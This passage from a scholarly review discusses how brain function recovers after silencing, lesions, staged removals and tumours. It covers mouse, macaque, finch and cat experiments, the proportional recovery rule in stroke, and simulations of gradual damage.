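Other mice regained an ability after several days of silencing, though each silencing lasted only a second. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, Sato, Itokazu and colleagues trained mice to move their eyes towards a light. A small part of frontal cortex in each hemisphere mainly controls eye movements towards the opposite side. The researchers silenced this area in one hemisphere for one second on randomly chosen trials, starting when the light appeared.

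On the first day, eight mice moved their eyes within that second on 7 per cent of silenced trials, compared with 40 per cent of normal trials. After about six days, the figures were 45 and 53 per cent, and no longer differed significantly. Homeostatic recovery is unlikely to explain this change because the area was active between silenced trials and for the rest of the day.

Sato and colleagues then looked for the source of the recovery by imaging the same neurons in the opposite hemisphere of six mice before and after the days of silencing. The number of neurons that preferred eye movements towards their own side, the direction that silencing had impaired, rose from 18 to 69, while the number that preferred the other direction fell from 78 to 40. Mice that practised for several days without effective silencing did not show this shift.

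In four mice, the researchers finally silenced both hemispheres. The share of silenced trials with a movement in the first second, which had risen from 10 to 56 per cent during the recovery, fell to 19 per cent. Silencing two areas removes more input from downstream circuits than silencing one, so this deficit alone could be an off-target effect. Together with the change in the neurons' preferences, it is good evidence of vicarious takeover, in which a region takes on a function it did not previously perform. Since no tissue had died, the result also shows that takeover does not require injury.

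### The three-stage experiment in visual cortex

In a preprint, Quintana and colleagues used recovery of this kind to test whether an area is permissive or instructive. Their three-stage experiment used 13 mice that licked when they saw a striped patch on a screen. The researchers varied the patch's contrast and measured each mouse's detection threshold, the contrast at which its hit rate was halfway between the lowest and highest values of a fitted curve. They silenced primary visual cortex (V1) on the side opposite the patch, using an inhibitory protein in its excitatory neurons.

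| Stage | Light | Prediction if V1 is permissive | Prediction if V1 is instructive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent, 6 days | About 2 seconds, on a third of trials | Deficit | Deficit | Deficit |
| Persistent, 6 days | The whole session, about an hour | Recovery | Recovery, if another circuit can replace V1 | Recovery |
| Intermittent again, 4 days analysed | About 2 seconds, on a third of trials | No deficit | Deficit | Deficit |

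Between stages, the mice had a transition day with half a session of each kind of silencing. On the first of these days, their thresholds under persistent light were not significantly better than on intermittently silenced trials, so they had not clearly begun to recover. It is unclear how soon they did, because the preprint's main text reports a substantial recovery on the first full day of persistent silencing, but the p-values in the figure legend support the opposite conclusion. The evidence is more consistent by the sixth day, when thresholds under persistent light did not differ significantly from those on unsilenced trials in the next full session.

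In that next session, intermittent silencing again raised the detection threshold in the 11 mice included in the comparison. By the fourth day of the last stage, all 13 mice had thresholds on silenced trials similar to those at the end of the first stage. The return of the deficit also shows that the mice had not recovered merely because the light had stopped working.

Quintana and colleagues argue that homeostasis cannot explain the renewed deficit. If downstream areas had adjusted to the loss of V1 and this adjustment had worn off before the last stage began, it should also have worn off between the daily sessions of persistent silencing, when V1 was active. The mice would then have performed poorly at the start of each session, but their hit rates in the first fifth of a session were similar to those at the end of the previous one.

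This is a reasonable argument that the mice did not recover through homeostasis, but the experiment left little time for homeostasis to act. Sessions lasted 57 minutes on average, and V1 then worked normally for about 23 hours. At the rate Otchy and colleagues measured in finches, homeostasis would restore only about a quarter of the lost activity in an hour without input. After a lesion the loss is continuous, so homeostasis could still contribute to recovery from V1 lesions even if it played no part here.

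On the second transition day, the mice had persistent light for the first half of the session and intermittent light for the second. In the second half, they already did worse on silenced trials than on unsilenced ones. This is further evidence against a homeostatic adjustment that takes hours to develop, which would be unlikely to disappear so quickly. The evidence is not decisive, because thresholds on the silenced trials were not significantly worse than under persistent light earlier in the session.

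Mice might also learn to cope with the loss of tonic drive, so ruling out homeostasis does not by itself show that V1 is instructive. For example, a mouse might lick in response to weaker evidence when every trial in a session is difficult, and stop doing so once most trials are easy again. Performance would then recover under persistent silencing and deteriorate when intermittent silencing resumed, as it did.

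Mice could also have learned to use V1's remaining activity, because persistent light reduced firing by only 76 per cent in recordings from three mice. Lesions in another seven mice provide some evidence against this. Their contrast detection was much better 7 to 10 days after the researchers removed V1 than on the first day, so other areas can support much of the task.

Lack of practice may also explain why O'Sullivan's mice did not recover. Each had at most four sessions of sustained silencing and did not perform the task during the four-hour wait, so their experience was closer to the first transition day than to six days of persistent silencing. But practice is not always enough. Quintana's mice did not recover over six days of intermittent silencing, while Sato's recovered on a similar schedule. This may be because Sato's mice had a matching area in the other hemisphere that already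 took part in eye movements, whereas a patch on one side of a mouse's view mainly reaches V1 in the opposite hemisphere.

Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default circuit for detecting contrast and therefore instructive. V1 is instructive only in their looser sense, not by Otchy's definition, because other areas can replace it, so "default" describes the result better. The lesioned mice did not fully regain their contrast sensitivity, so V1 may still supply something that no other area can. But the mice had also lost many neurons in the visual thalamus on the side of the lesion, and this loss could explain the remaining deficit.

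## Following recovery after permanent lesions

Researchers can follow recovery from a permanent lesion for months or years. A slowly growing tumour may give other regions time to take over before it destroys the tissue, but a stroke or surgical lesion causes its deficit at once. *Is there a correlation between functional recovery of manual dexterity after motor cortex lesion* (Rouiller, 2026) describes 13 macaques with damage to the primary motor cortex (M1). At first they could not pick up any food pellets with the affected hand. Their scores then rose, but usually stayed below their pre-lesion level.

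### What a recovered score can hide

After a lesion, a monkey's score for retrieving pellets may rise because the animal has regained its original movement or because it has found another way to get them. In either case, the movement may now depend on a region that did not control it before, a change called vicarious takeover. Researchers can tell the original movement from a new one by filming the hand, but they have to intervene in the brain to detect takeover.

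Hoogewoud, Hamadjida and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion*, filmed six macaques before and after a toxin lesion of the hand area in M1. The monkeys took pellets from narrow slots, usually between thumb and index finger. Horizontal slots were harder because the monkey had to turn its wrist. Three monkeys changed their mix of movements for these slots, and their scores returned to only 11, 36 and 60 per cent of their pre-lesion level. The three that kept their old mix reached 77, 90 and 91 per cent.

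The vertical slots showed no such relationship. One monkey took as many pellets from them as before the lesion, but with a significantly different mix of movements. This change does not necessarily mean that the monkey was compensating for a deficit, since most of the monkeys used the simplest movement at least as often as before.

A test that records only whether a task was completed may miss a deficit. In *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension*, two macaques could still complete reaches to a touchscreen in the two weeks after an M1 lesion, but their reaches took longer and followed less direct paths.

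Training can affect which kind of recovery occurs. Hoogewoud and colleagues cite an experiment in which intensively trained monkeys regained their original precision grip, while untrained monkeys mainly used other strategies. In studies with much larger lesions, the original movements did not return.

### Hand maps in squirrel monkeys

Researchers map surviving motor cortex by lowering an electrode into it at many points, passing a weak current and noting which part of the body moves. Remapping is a change in this map, for example when a site that used to move the elbow now moves the fingers.

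Randolph Nudo and colleagues (1996), in *Neural Substrates for the Effects of Rehabilitative Training on Motor Recovery After Ischemic Infarct*, caused a small stroke in the hand area of squirrel monkeys' motor cortex, then trained them to take food from small wells with the affected hand. The monkeys regained their skill and kept the rest of the hand area. In some, hand sites spread into cortex that had previously moved the elbow and shoulder. Nudo and Milliken found that the hand area next to the stroke shrank in monkeys without such training.

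Training therefore changed the map, but the change may not have caused the recovery. The untrained monkeys' deficit was also transient, even though their hand area had shrunk. Using the hand more could have enlarged the map. In rats with damage to the forelimb cortex on one side, neurons on the other side grow new branches and synapses, partly because the rats rely more on the good limb.

*Reduction of the hand representation in the ipsilateral primary motor cortex* shows more directly that a cortical map can change without supporting recovery. Researchers cut the pathway from the cortex to the hand on one side of the spinal cord in monkeys' necks. The hand map changed in the hemisphere on the same side as the cut, which mainly controls the other hand. But silencing that hemisphere did not reduce the recovered dexterity of the affected hand.

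Changes in activity don't prove compensation either. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* describes recordings from both premotor cortices of two macaques while muscimol inactivated M1 on one side. The monkeys resumed the task about half an hour after the injection, and by then premotor activity had already changed in both hemispheres. Such a rapid change could be the start of compensation or it could be diaschisis.

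### Silencing the supposed substitute

A stronger test is to silence or destroy the supposed substitute after the animal has recovered. If the deficit returns, the recovered behaviour depends on that region, at least at the time of the test. The experimenter also needs to silence the same region in intact animals. If that causes an equal deficit, the region may just be doing what it did before the lesion.

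In an early version of the test in 1950, Glees and Cole removed the small area of macaque motor cortex that moved the thumb, and the monkeys recovered. Electrically stimulating the cortex bordering the lesion then produced thumb movements, and removing that cortex brought the deficit back. The return of the deficit is better evidence that the bordering cortex had taken over than the stimulation map alone, but that cortex may already have contributed to thumb movements before the first lesion.

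Liu and Rouiller (1999), in *Mechanisms of recovery of dexterity following unilateral lesion of the sensorimotor cortex*, found that an area further from the lesion, the premotor cortex, took over some of the lost function. They destroyed the hand area of M1 in two macaques with a toxin, which also spread into the neighbouring touch area. The monkeys lost all dexterity in the affected hand for one to two months, then recovered to 30 per cent of their original dexterity score over the next three to four months. Stimulating M1 in either hemisphere no longer moved the recovered hand, and silencing M1 with muscimol did not change the score. Silencing the premotor cortex on the damaged side abolished the recovered dexterity.

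Hoogewoud and colleagues repeated the test in five more monkeys and reanalysed the original two. Besides counting pellets, they measured how long each monkey took to lift out a pellet after a finger touched it. The table shows how many monkeys took longer after muscimol on the damaged side.

| Area silenced | Horizontal slots | Vertical slots |
|---|---|---|
| What remained of M1 and its surroundings | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
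| Dorsal premotor cortex | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Ventral premotor cortex | 2 of 5, and 1 mixed result | 1 of 5, and 1 mixed result |
| Both premotor areas together | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The finer measure showed that silencing M1 affected performance on the horizontal slots even in the two original monkeys. In general, silencing the remaining M1 had more effect after small lesions, probably because more of the surrounding hand cortex had survived. The other hand was largely unaffected, which makes general fatigue an unlikely explanation. But each monkey had only one session per area, and each comparison used only five slots of each kind.

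The result for dorsal premotor cortex is the best evidence of takeover, because silencing it in intact monkeys had not impaired their dexterity in an earlier experiment. But premotor cortex may have been able to support the grip all along, with M1 masking its loss in the intact monkeys but not in the recovered ones, whose M1 was lesioned. If so, something must have prevented premotor cortex from supporting the grip in the weeks after the lesion. Diaschisis could have done so, in which case dexterity returned as the diaschisis resolved.

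The region on which recovery depends can also change. In *Temporal Plasticity Involved in Recovery from Manual Dexterity Deficit after Motor Cortex Lesion*, Murata, Higo and colleagues (2015) found that both ventral premotor cortex and the M1 tissue around the lesion were involved in macaques' recovery. They concluded that ventral premotor cortex was important soon after dexterity returned, while the tissue around the lesion contributed mainly later.

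A press release from RIKEN (2015), a Japanese research institute involved in the work, adds that silencing the tissue around the lesion site impaired several types of grip before the damage, but only the precision grip late in recovery. That tissue was therefore already part of the hand system, but its role changed. The lesions were also much smaller than most strokes, as RIKEN points out, so more nearby tissue survived than in a typical stroke patient.

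Timing may also explain apparently conflicting results about the undamaged hemisphere. In the experiment described above, silencing M1 on the same side as a spinal lesion had no effect on recovered dexterity. In other monkeys with a spinal lesion, that area was active early in recovery, and silencing it affected the return of dexterity. The lesions also differed, so the experiments do not establish that timing caused the different results.

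Individual animals may also depend on different regions. *Functional near-infrared-spectroscopy-based measurement of changes in cortical activity in macaques* describes two monkeys whose ventral premotor cortex became more active as they recovered from a stroke. In one, injecting muscimol on the damaged side brought back a deficit with small wells but not large ones. In the other, muscimol caused a significant deficit only when injected on the undamaged side. Averaging their results could hide the contribution of either region.

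Magnetic stimulation through the skull can briefly disrupt a brain region in patients. Heidi Johansen-Berg and colleagues (2002), in *The role of ipsilateral premotor cortex in hand movement after stroke*, stimulated dorsal premotor cortex in the undamaged hemisphere 100 milliseconds after a signal to move. This slowed patients' responses with the affected hand but had no such effect in healthy people. The slowing was greater in more impaired patients. The undamaged hemisphere therefore seems to contribute to movement after a stroke, mostly in patients who have recovered poorly.

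Silencing the healthy hemisphere can also help recovery. In *Combining robotic training and inactivation of the healthy hemisphere restores pre-stroke motor patterns in mice*, researchers expected silencing to relieve inhibition of the cortex around the stroke. Mice that received both silencing and robotic training regained their pre-stroke movements. Activity in the healthy hemisphere may therefore support recovery in one case and impede it in another.

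Silencing a region may bring the deficit back even if the region is only permissive, meaning that it supports recovery without controlling the movement. *The Ventral Striatum is a Key Node for Functional Recovery* describes how the return of finger dexterity after spinal injury in monkeys depends on the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation. A monkey may need this region to practise, but that alone would not show that the region had taken over finger control.

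### Makin and Krakauer's argument against reorganisation

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that people and animals recover but dispute the usual explanation, that the cortex reorganises. They define reorganisation as a cortical area acquiring a qualitatively new function. They re-examine ten well-known studies, including work on stroke, amputation and blindness, and argue that the areas were using capacities they already had. Inputs that were too weak to have a visible effect may grow stronger or escape inhibition. Practice can then improve what the surviving circuits do, much as it does in a healthy brain.

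The premotor results fit this argument well because premotor cortex already sends axons to the spinal cord. Hoogewoud and colleagues note that M1 supplies only about half of the frontal lobe's projection there. Sato and colleagues' imaging in mice also fits, since some neurons in the opposite hemisphere already preferred the impaired direction before the days of silencing.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A region can take over a new function using connections it already had, which would be vicarious takeover but not reorganisation in Makin and Krakauer's sense. To refute them, researchers would have to show that the region could not have performed the function before the lesion, which is much harder than showing that it did not.

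*Functional compensation after lesions* (Kaiser, 2020) describes experiments in which kittens lost their main visual areas in the first weeks of life and a neighbouring area, PMLS, compensated. PMLS neurons already responded to the direction of movement to some extent, but they became selective for the orientation of lines only after the lesion. This looks like a new function, though it arose in a brain that was still developing.

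Kaiser also used a map of 65 regions of the cat brain to test whether the pattern of connections could have predicted the substitute. One measure, the matching index, divides the number of connections that two regions share by the number that at least one of them has. PMLS came second on this index, with 0.512 to another area's 0.525. A measure based on the whole network placed PMLS closest to the lost areas by a clear margin. The substitute was thus already well placed to receive visual information, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. But this is a single case, and Kaiser knew of no research on whether the other area can also compensate.

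Evidence of new connections more directly challenges the view that adult brains only strengthen existing ones. Numa Dancause and colleagues reported in 2005 that, after an M1 lesion in squirrel monkeys, premotor axons grew towards the cortical area that processes touch from the hand. Yamamoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Premotor Cortical-Cerebellar Reorganization in a Macaque Model of Primary Motor Cortical Lesion*, found signs of rewiring between ventral premotor cortex and the cerebellum in macaques that had recovered from an M1 lesion. These results do not establish that the new connections carry a new function, or that recovery depends on them. To establish either, experimenters would have to silence only those connections.

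Newer evidence from amputees supports Makin and Krakauer. Hunter Schone and colleagues (2025), including Makin, scanned three adults before and after each had an arm amputated. The brain's map of the missing hand remained stable, and the neighbouring lip area did not expand into it. This undermines a standard example of remapping, but the participants had lost a limb, not brain tissue. A stroke destroys part of the map, so surviving regions may change in ways they do not after amputation.

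### Song that returns while activity stays abnormal

A damaged circuit may also recover its function without returning to its original state. In a recent experiment, researchers permanently disabled many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, the area that controls the timing of a zebra finch's song. They used a virus to make these neurons produce part of the tetanus toxin, which lets them fire but stops them from releasing neurotransmitter.

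The birds sang normally for a day or two. Their songs then broke down, and within ten days of the injection no longer resembled the originals. The songs remained highly variable for weeks, and the researchers expected the damage to be permanent. But after 40 to 70 days the original songs began to return, and by about day 70 all the treated birds sang much as they had before.

Neural activity recovered less fully than the song. In recordings made in darkness during the birds' normal sleep period, HVC neurons fired more than normal three days after the injection, but less than normal by day 20 and still on day 70. RA, the next area in the song pathway, showed the opposite pattern. Some features of HVC activity returned to normal as the song recovered, including the timing of spikes relative to a slow rhythm.

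After the Nif lesions, by contrast, activity in HVC recovered along with the song. The experiments suggest that circuits can regain a behaviour either by returning to their earlier activity or by developing a different pattern that also produces it. However, the researchers could not record individual HVC neurons during song throughout recovery. They compared different birds at each stage, with four on day 70, and activity during song may have been closer to normal than activity at night.

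The recovery also did not require LMAN, an area that young finches need to learn a song and adults need for some later changes to it. Three birds lost and regained their songs in the same way even though the researchers had largely destroyed their LMAN beforehand. This is evidence against ordinary relearning, and the researchers suggest that the mechanism is partly local and homeostatic and does not require practice. But these birds sang throughout the two months, so the experiment does not show whether they would have recovered without practice.

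By day 25, HVC contained about three times as many microglia, which are immune cells that can remodel synapses. A marker for these cells had returned to normal by day 90. The microglia may have helped rebuild the circuit, but they may equally have contributed to the breakdown of the song.

### The proportional recovery rule

Patients also recover from stroke spontaneously, and in 2008 Shyam Prabhakaran and colleagues, including Krakauer, proposed a rule for how much. They used the Fugl-Meyer scale, which scores arm movements from 0 to 66. Because it grades particular movements, patients have less scope to raise their scores with a new strategy than in a test of whether they can complete a task. Over the first three to six months, the rule predicts that

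gain ≈ 0.7 × (66 − initial score)

A patient who starts at 36 has lost 30 points and should regain about 21, finishing at 57. Many patients with severe initial paralysis recover far less than the rule predicts. If the others regain the same proportion whatever therapy they receive, a common biological process probably drives much of their early recovery. The resolution of diaschisis is one candidate.

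The main evidence for the rule was a strong correlation between how much function patients had lost and how much they regained. Thomas Hope and colleagues (2019), in *Recovery after stroke: not so proportional after all?*, object that such a correlation can arise from the way researchers calculate the gain. If X is the initial score and Y the later one, the gain is Y − X, so researchers are correlating X with a quantity that already contains X.

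The size of the problem depends on r, the correlation between X and Y, and on k, the standard deviation of Y divided by that of X:

correlation of X with (Y − X) = (rk − 1) / √(1 + k² − 2rk)

Suppose that initial and later scores are uncorrelated (r = 0) and equally variable (k = 1). The formula then gives a correlation of −0.71 between initial score and improvement, so patients with lower initial scores appear to gain more in a fairly regular way. The scale's maximum of 66 makes this worse, because scores bunch together near the top as patients recover, which lowers k. With k = 0.5 and r still at zero, the correlation between initial score and improvement is −0.89.

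A slope of 0.7 does not show that patients follow the rule either. A straight line fitted to gains against initial losses has a slope of 1 − rk, which equals 0.7 whenever rk = 0.3. If every patient followed the rule exactly, r would be 1 and k would be 0.3, but r = 0.5 and k = 0.6 give the same slope. In the second case, the correlation between loss and gain would be 0.80, even though initial scores would explain only 25 per cent of the variation in final scores.

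Robinson Kundert and colleagues (2019), again including Krakauer, replied in *What the Proportional Recovery Rule Is (and Is Not)* that the data as a whole largely fit the rule as a description of populations. They think critics focus too much on whether it predicts individual patients' outcomes. That is a reasonable defence of the average, but an average gain of 70 per cent is weak evidence for a shared mechanism if individuals vary widely around it.

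All six macaques that Hoogewoud and colleagues filmed fell to a score of zero, so a proportional rule would predict the same percentage of recovery for each, but their total scores returned to between 38 and 98 per cent of the original. These results do not refute the rule in patients, because the monkeys were scored by pellet counts, not the Fugl-Meyer scale, and three had received an antibody meant to promote nerve growth. A fairer test would check whether the rule predicts new patients' final scores from their initial scores more accurately than assuming the same final score for everyone, and would include patients with severe paralysis.

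## Damage that comes in stages or grows slowly

Hoogewoud's macaques lost the hand area of M1 all at once, and their total scores never quite returned to the original level. They might have recovered better if the experimenters had destroyed the area in stages, several weeks apart. In some experiments, animals that lose an area in two or more operations have a smaller deficit than animals that lose it in one, a difference known as the serial lesion effect. Both groups end up missing the same tissue, so the site and size of the lesion stay roughly constant while the time to adjust varies. By contrast, comparisons of silencing with lesions change the method as well as the timing.

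### Removing an area in several operations

Margaret Kennard saw signs of the effect in experiments published in 1936, which showed that infant monkeys recover movement faster than adults after brain damage. Damage to both hemispheres caused permanent deficits at every age, but adults recovered to some extent if more than four weeks separated the operations. In 1946 Ades and Raab reported that monkeys recovered movement after area 4, the primary motor cortex, was removed in two stages. In 1951 Stewart and Ades studied whether the time between temporal lobe lesions affected monkeys' recovery of a learned habit.

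*A Search for the Spatial Engram Within the Frontal Lobes of Monkeys* (Butters, Pandya and colleagues, 1972) compared removing the cortex in and around the sulcus principalis, a groove in the frontal lobe, in stages with removing it all at once. One of the tasks was delayed alternation. Food lay under a plaque on the left or right and moved to the other side after each correct choice, so the monkey had to remember its last choice for five seconds. In another task, place reversal, the food stayed on one side until the monkey had learned where it was, and then the experimenters switched it to the other.

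Monkeys that lost the sulcus on both sides in stages did better than those that lost it at once. The staged group performed normally on some of the place reversals and on a delayed-response task, and partly recovered delayed alternation. The same final lesion can therefore cause different deficits depending on whether it happened at once or in stages. In Seghier and Price's notation, L → S may be true when L happens at once and false when the same L happens in stages.

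Two other experiments in the paper show how closely the staged and single-stage lesions must match for this conclusion to hold. In the first, none of the five monkeys that lost the middle third of the sulcus relearned delayed alternation within 1,000 trials, or about five weeks of daily testing. All six that lost the front or back third relearned it, although their lesions were about as large. In the second, one monkey failed after losing only 15 per cent of the sulcus, all from the middle. If a surgeon working in stages missed a few millimetres of the middle third, the monkey might perform well because of the spared tissue, and the experimenters could mistake this for a benefit of staging.

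Two of the five monkeys that failed had already undergone two operations on other areas and had relearned the task after each. The earlier surgery and extra practice did not protect them when they lost the middle third in a single operation. Two animals are weak evidence, but their failure suggests that staged surgery helps only when the critical area itself is removed in stages.

One possible reason that staging the damage helps is that removing part of an area deprives connected regions of less input than removing all of it. Diaschisis should then be milder, and homeostatic recovery could make up each loss before the next operation. But Kennard's adult monkeys needed more than four weeks between operations, which is longer than homeostatic recovery usually takes. Relearning and gradual vicarious takeover by another region fit that interval better.

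Animals operated on in stages also have more time to recover, and often more practice, than animals operated on once. If both groups begin testing two weeks after their last operation, the staged group has had longer since its first. The single-operation group might do as well if it were given the same amount of time. The failure of the monkeys after 1,000 trials makes a quick catch-up unlikely, though they might have improved over several months.

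### Experiments in which staging did not help

Other experimenters found no benefit from making lesions in stages. Isaacson and Schmaltz (1968) saw none when they destroyed the hippocampus in two operations, and Dawson, Conrad and Lynch (1973) found that hippocampal lesions produced a similar syndrome whether made in one stage or two. LeVere and Weiss (1973) found that staging lesions of the dorsal hippocampus did not preserve spatial reversal learning in rats. In the neocortex, Kircher and colleagues (1970) found that simultaneous and successive removals equally impaired rats' memory for a black-white discrimination. The literature already contained conflicting results when Finger, Walbran and Stein reviewed the serial lesion effect in 1973.

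Animals sometimes recover better when brain tissue is removed in stages, but researchers still need to explain when staging helps. *Rewiring neurotransmission after parietal damage in the human brain*, a project summary from France's national research agency (ANR), overstates the effect by calling recovery after staged removals "consistently better".

More time between operations will not help if no surviving structure can do the work of the missing area, which may be why several of the failures involve the hippocampus. An animal's experience between operations may also matter. Petrinovich and Carew (1969) found that the effect of this experience on how well animals retained a brightness discrimination depended on the size of the lesion. Two experiments with the same interval could therefore get different results because one group of animals had more opportunity to use the affected ability.

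How an experimenter divides the lesion could also matter. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* describes two macaques that lost the sulcus principalis on the left and, about seven months later, on the right. Their performance fell significantly after the second operation and recovered only weakly over the next 12 weeks, so a substantial deficit can remain even after a long interval between operations. Because both monkeys had staged lesions, we can't tell whether a single operation would have left them worse off.

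One possible reason is that the second operation removes the substitute. Sato's mice lost many of their recovered eye movements when the researchers silenced both hemispheres. An animal that recovers from a left-sided lesion by relying on the right side will similarly lose recovered function after a right-sided lesion. Removing small parts of an area on both sides at each stage would avoid this problem if the substitute lies outside the area.

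### Slow-growing tumours and strokes

Some patients lose brain tissue slowly through disease. One cause is a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing tumour that arises from glial cells, which support neurons. Sallard and colleagues (2011) give a growth rate of about 4 millimetres a year over seven to eight years, which adds up to roughly 3 centimetres. A stroke can destroy a similar amount of tissue within hours.

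According to ANR, 95 per cent of people with slow-growing tumours could have surgery without detectable functional consequences, sometimes after losing very large amounts of tissue, whereas patients with strokes often recover poorly. *Intraoperative functional remapping unveils evolving patterns of cortical plasticity* (Ng, Valdes and colleagues, 2023) treats the timing of an injury, along with its extent and severity, as a factor in how well the brain reorganises.

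Bonnetblanc, Desmurget and Duffau (2006), in *Gliomes de bas grade et plasticité cérébrale*, argue that the brain begins to compensate before surgery, as the tumour grows, and continues during and after the operation. They describe contributions from tissue around the tumour, distant areas in the same hemisphere and the matching area in the opposite hemisphere. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* cites an extreme case in which a slow-growing glioma developed in the primary motor cortex and the motor area shifted backwards across the central sulcus, the groove that separates it from the cortex for touch.

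Surgeons can look for such changes by operating while the patient is awake. They pass a weak current into a small area of cortex as the patient speaks or moves. If this repeatedly disrupts the task, they treat the area as critical and leave it in place. *Neuroplasticity* reports that some areas critical at a patient's first operation were no longer critical at a second. This suggests that the brain's dependence on an area can change while a person lives with a tumour, although the first result might have reflected an off-target effect of the sudden disruption.

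Patients with larger tumours showed less change between operations. *Neuroplasticity* suggests that their brains had already compensated before the first operation. Larger tumours may also leave a smaller amount of healthy tissue that could take over, and the correlation does not distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing gliomas with strokes is much less controlled than staging a lesion in animals. Low-grade gliomas infiltrate the brain and integrate with the surrounding tissue, including at synapses, so neurons within the tumour's outline on a scan may still work. A patient who speaks normally with a glioma in a language area may therefore have lost less of that area than the scan suggests. Some patients have a deficit immediately after surgery and recover almost completely within three months. The removed tissue may have contributed to the function until the operation, so part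 of the compensation may have followed a sudden loss.

Surgeons can also choose which tissue to remove. Electrical mapping lets them spare critical cortex and the fibres beneath it, whereas a stroke damages whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied. People with low-grade gliomas are usually younger than people who have strokes, and the two diseases tend to affect different parts of the brain. The measured outcome also depends on the test. Sallard and colleagues note that standard clinical examinations are mostly normal in these glioma patients, but detailed testing can find mild cognitive disorders.

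Matching patients by the location of their damage removes one of these differences. *The impact of etiology in lesion-symptom mapping* describes a study in which Anderson and colleagues matched 17 patients with tumours to patients with strokes. The tumour patients performed substantially better and had relatively mild impairments. This is better evidence than a comparison of unmatched groups, but it cannot separate the effects of slow damage from those of incomplete damage, because lesions with the same outline on a scan can contain different numbers of surviving neurons.

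Tumour patients' deficits can also be specific and pronounced. Shallice and colleagues found selective visuospatial deficits in a series of tumour patients, including dissociations between abilities. *The impact of etiology in lesion-symptom mapping* reports that patients with tumours and strokes had similar cognitive profiles overall, although their damage differed in size and location. Where the damage overlapped, its cognitive effects differed between the groups. A map of function based on one disease may therefore not apply to the other.

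High-grade gliomas also infiltrate tissue, but they grow faster than low-grade ones. Patients with high-grade gliomas more often have obvious neurological deficits, as the slow-growth explanation predicts. However, *Direct Evidence of Plasticity within Human Primary Motor and Somatosensory Cortices* used electrical stimulation and found that reorganisation was relatively common in patients with glioblastoma, a fast-growing tumour. Reorganisation evidently does not require many years, though the brain has longer to adjust to a glioblastoma than to a stroke.

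A tumour's growth rate may also affect which regions compensate. *Plasticity of the Primary Motor Cortex in Patients with Primary Brain Tumors* reports that 10 of 13 patients recruited tissue near the injury, particularly those with small tumours far from the primary motor cortex. Eight patients, including some of those 10, recruited the motor cortex on the opposite side. Their tumours tended to be larger, closer to the motor cortex and faster growing. The study had too few patients to tell which of these properties mattered.

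A closer human equivalent of the animal experiments would compare patients whose glioma is removed in two planned operations with similar patients whose glioma is removed in one. No prospective study has made this comparison.

### A simulation of gradual loss

A computer simulation can impose the same loss at different speeds without differences in age, surgery or disease. Keidel, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2010), in *Solving the paradox of the equipotential and modular brain*, simulated stroke and slow-growing glioma in a neural network, a set of simple units whose connections change with training. They wanted to explain why cortex looks modular after a stroke, with each region having its own function, but equipotential in patients with gliomas, as if one region could take over another's function. Karl Lashley had argued for equipotential cortex in the 1920s, and Keidel and colleagues call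 their view "neo-Lashleyan".

Their explanation combines the pattern of connections, changes due to experience, and the time course of damage. A region with suitable connections is well placed to take on a task, and experience then tunes it to that task while other regions become tuned to different ones. After a sudden loss, the surviving regions have little capacity to take on an unfamiliar task. When the damage is gradual and learning continues, the network can move the task to other units while the original ones still contribute.

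A small example with invented numbers, much simpler than Keidel's network, shows why learning between losses can matter. Area A contributes a signal of 10 to a task, and another circuit, C, starts at 0. The animal succeeds if the two signals add up to at least 6. Whenever it succeeds and earns rewards, practice strengthens C until the total is back to 10. The experimenter removes all of A at once in one animal. In two others, she removes A in three operations, which reduce its signal by 4, 4 and 2, but she lets only one of these two animals practise between operations.

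| Stage | One operation: A + C | Stages with practice: A + C | Stages without practice: A + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 10 + 0: succeeds | 10 + 0: succeeds | 10 + 0: succeeds |
| After the first loss | 0 + 0: fails | 6 + 0: succeeds | 6 + 0: succeeds |
| After the first interval | 0 + 0: fails | 6 + 4: succeeds | 6 + 0: succeeds |
| After the second loss | No further loss | 2 + 4: succeeds | 2 + 0: fails |
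| After the second interval | 0 + 0: fails | 2 + 8: succeeds | 2 + 0: fails |
| After the last loss | No further loss | 0 + 8: succeeds | 0 + 0: fails |

The first animal practises too, but it never succeeds, so C never grows stronger. The second animal always has enough of the signal left to earn rewards, and C gradually replaces A. Spacing the losses doesn't change the outcome for the third animal, and it wouldn't for a language model whose connection strengths stay fixed during ablation.

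The example explains a permanent deficit only if failure prevents learning. This does not fit delayed alternation well, because a monkey that guesses between two plaques still finds food about half the time. It may learn little from those rewards, but Keidel and colleagues suggest that the remaining regions are already committed to other tasks, an explanation that does not depend on a lack of reward. If they are right, animals that lost the whole area in one stage should still benefit from training that gradually gives the affected task a larger share of the surviving cortex.

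Their result may depend on how they built and damaged the network. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* applied different kinds of damage to two other models. The pattern of impairment depended on both the kind of damage and the training examples in a model of semantic knowledge by Lambon Ralph and colleagues, but the kind of damage made no such difference in a model by Botvinick and Plaut. Keidel's simulation therefore shows that continued learning during gradual damage could explain the contrast between glioma and stroke, but it remains unknown how much of the glioma patients' advantage comes from learning rather than from surviving tissue inside the tumour.

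## Second lesions that restore a lost function

A second lesion usually adds to the damage of the first or removes whatever had begun to compensate for it, but it can also restore a lost function. In 1966 James Sprague described cats that had stopped responding to anything in one half of their visual field. After he damaged a second structure, on the other side of the brain, they responded to objects in that half again. This recovery is called the Sprague effect. The second lesion could not replace the missing tissue, so the surviving circuits must have been capable of the behaviour, and something must have been suppressing them.

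### Sprague's experiment

Each side of the brain mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field. The superior colliculus helps to trigger saccades and turns the head towards visual targets. It receives signals from the eyes and from the visual cortex on its own side.

Sprague removed a large area of visual cortex from one hemisphere of a cat's brain. When he removed it on the right, the cat ignored everything on its left, a deficit that *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuospatial function* describes as severe and permanent. He then removed the left superior colliculus, and the cat began turning towards objects on its left again. Cutting the collicular commissure, the bundle of fibres connecting the two colliculi, also restored the response without removing either colliculus.

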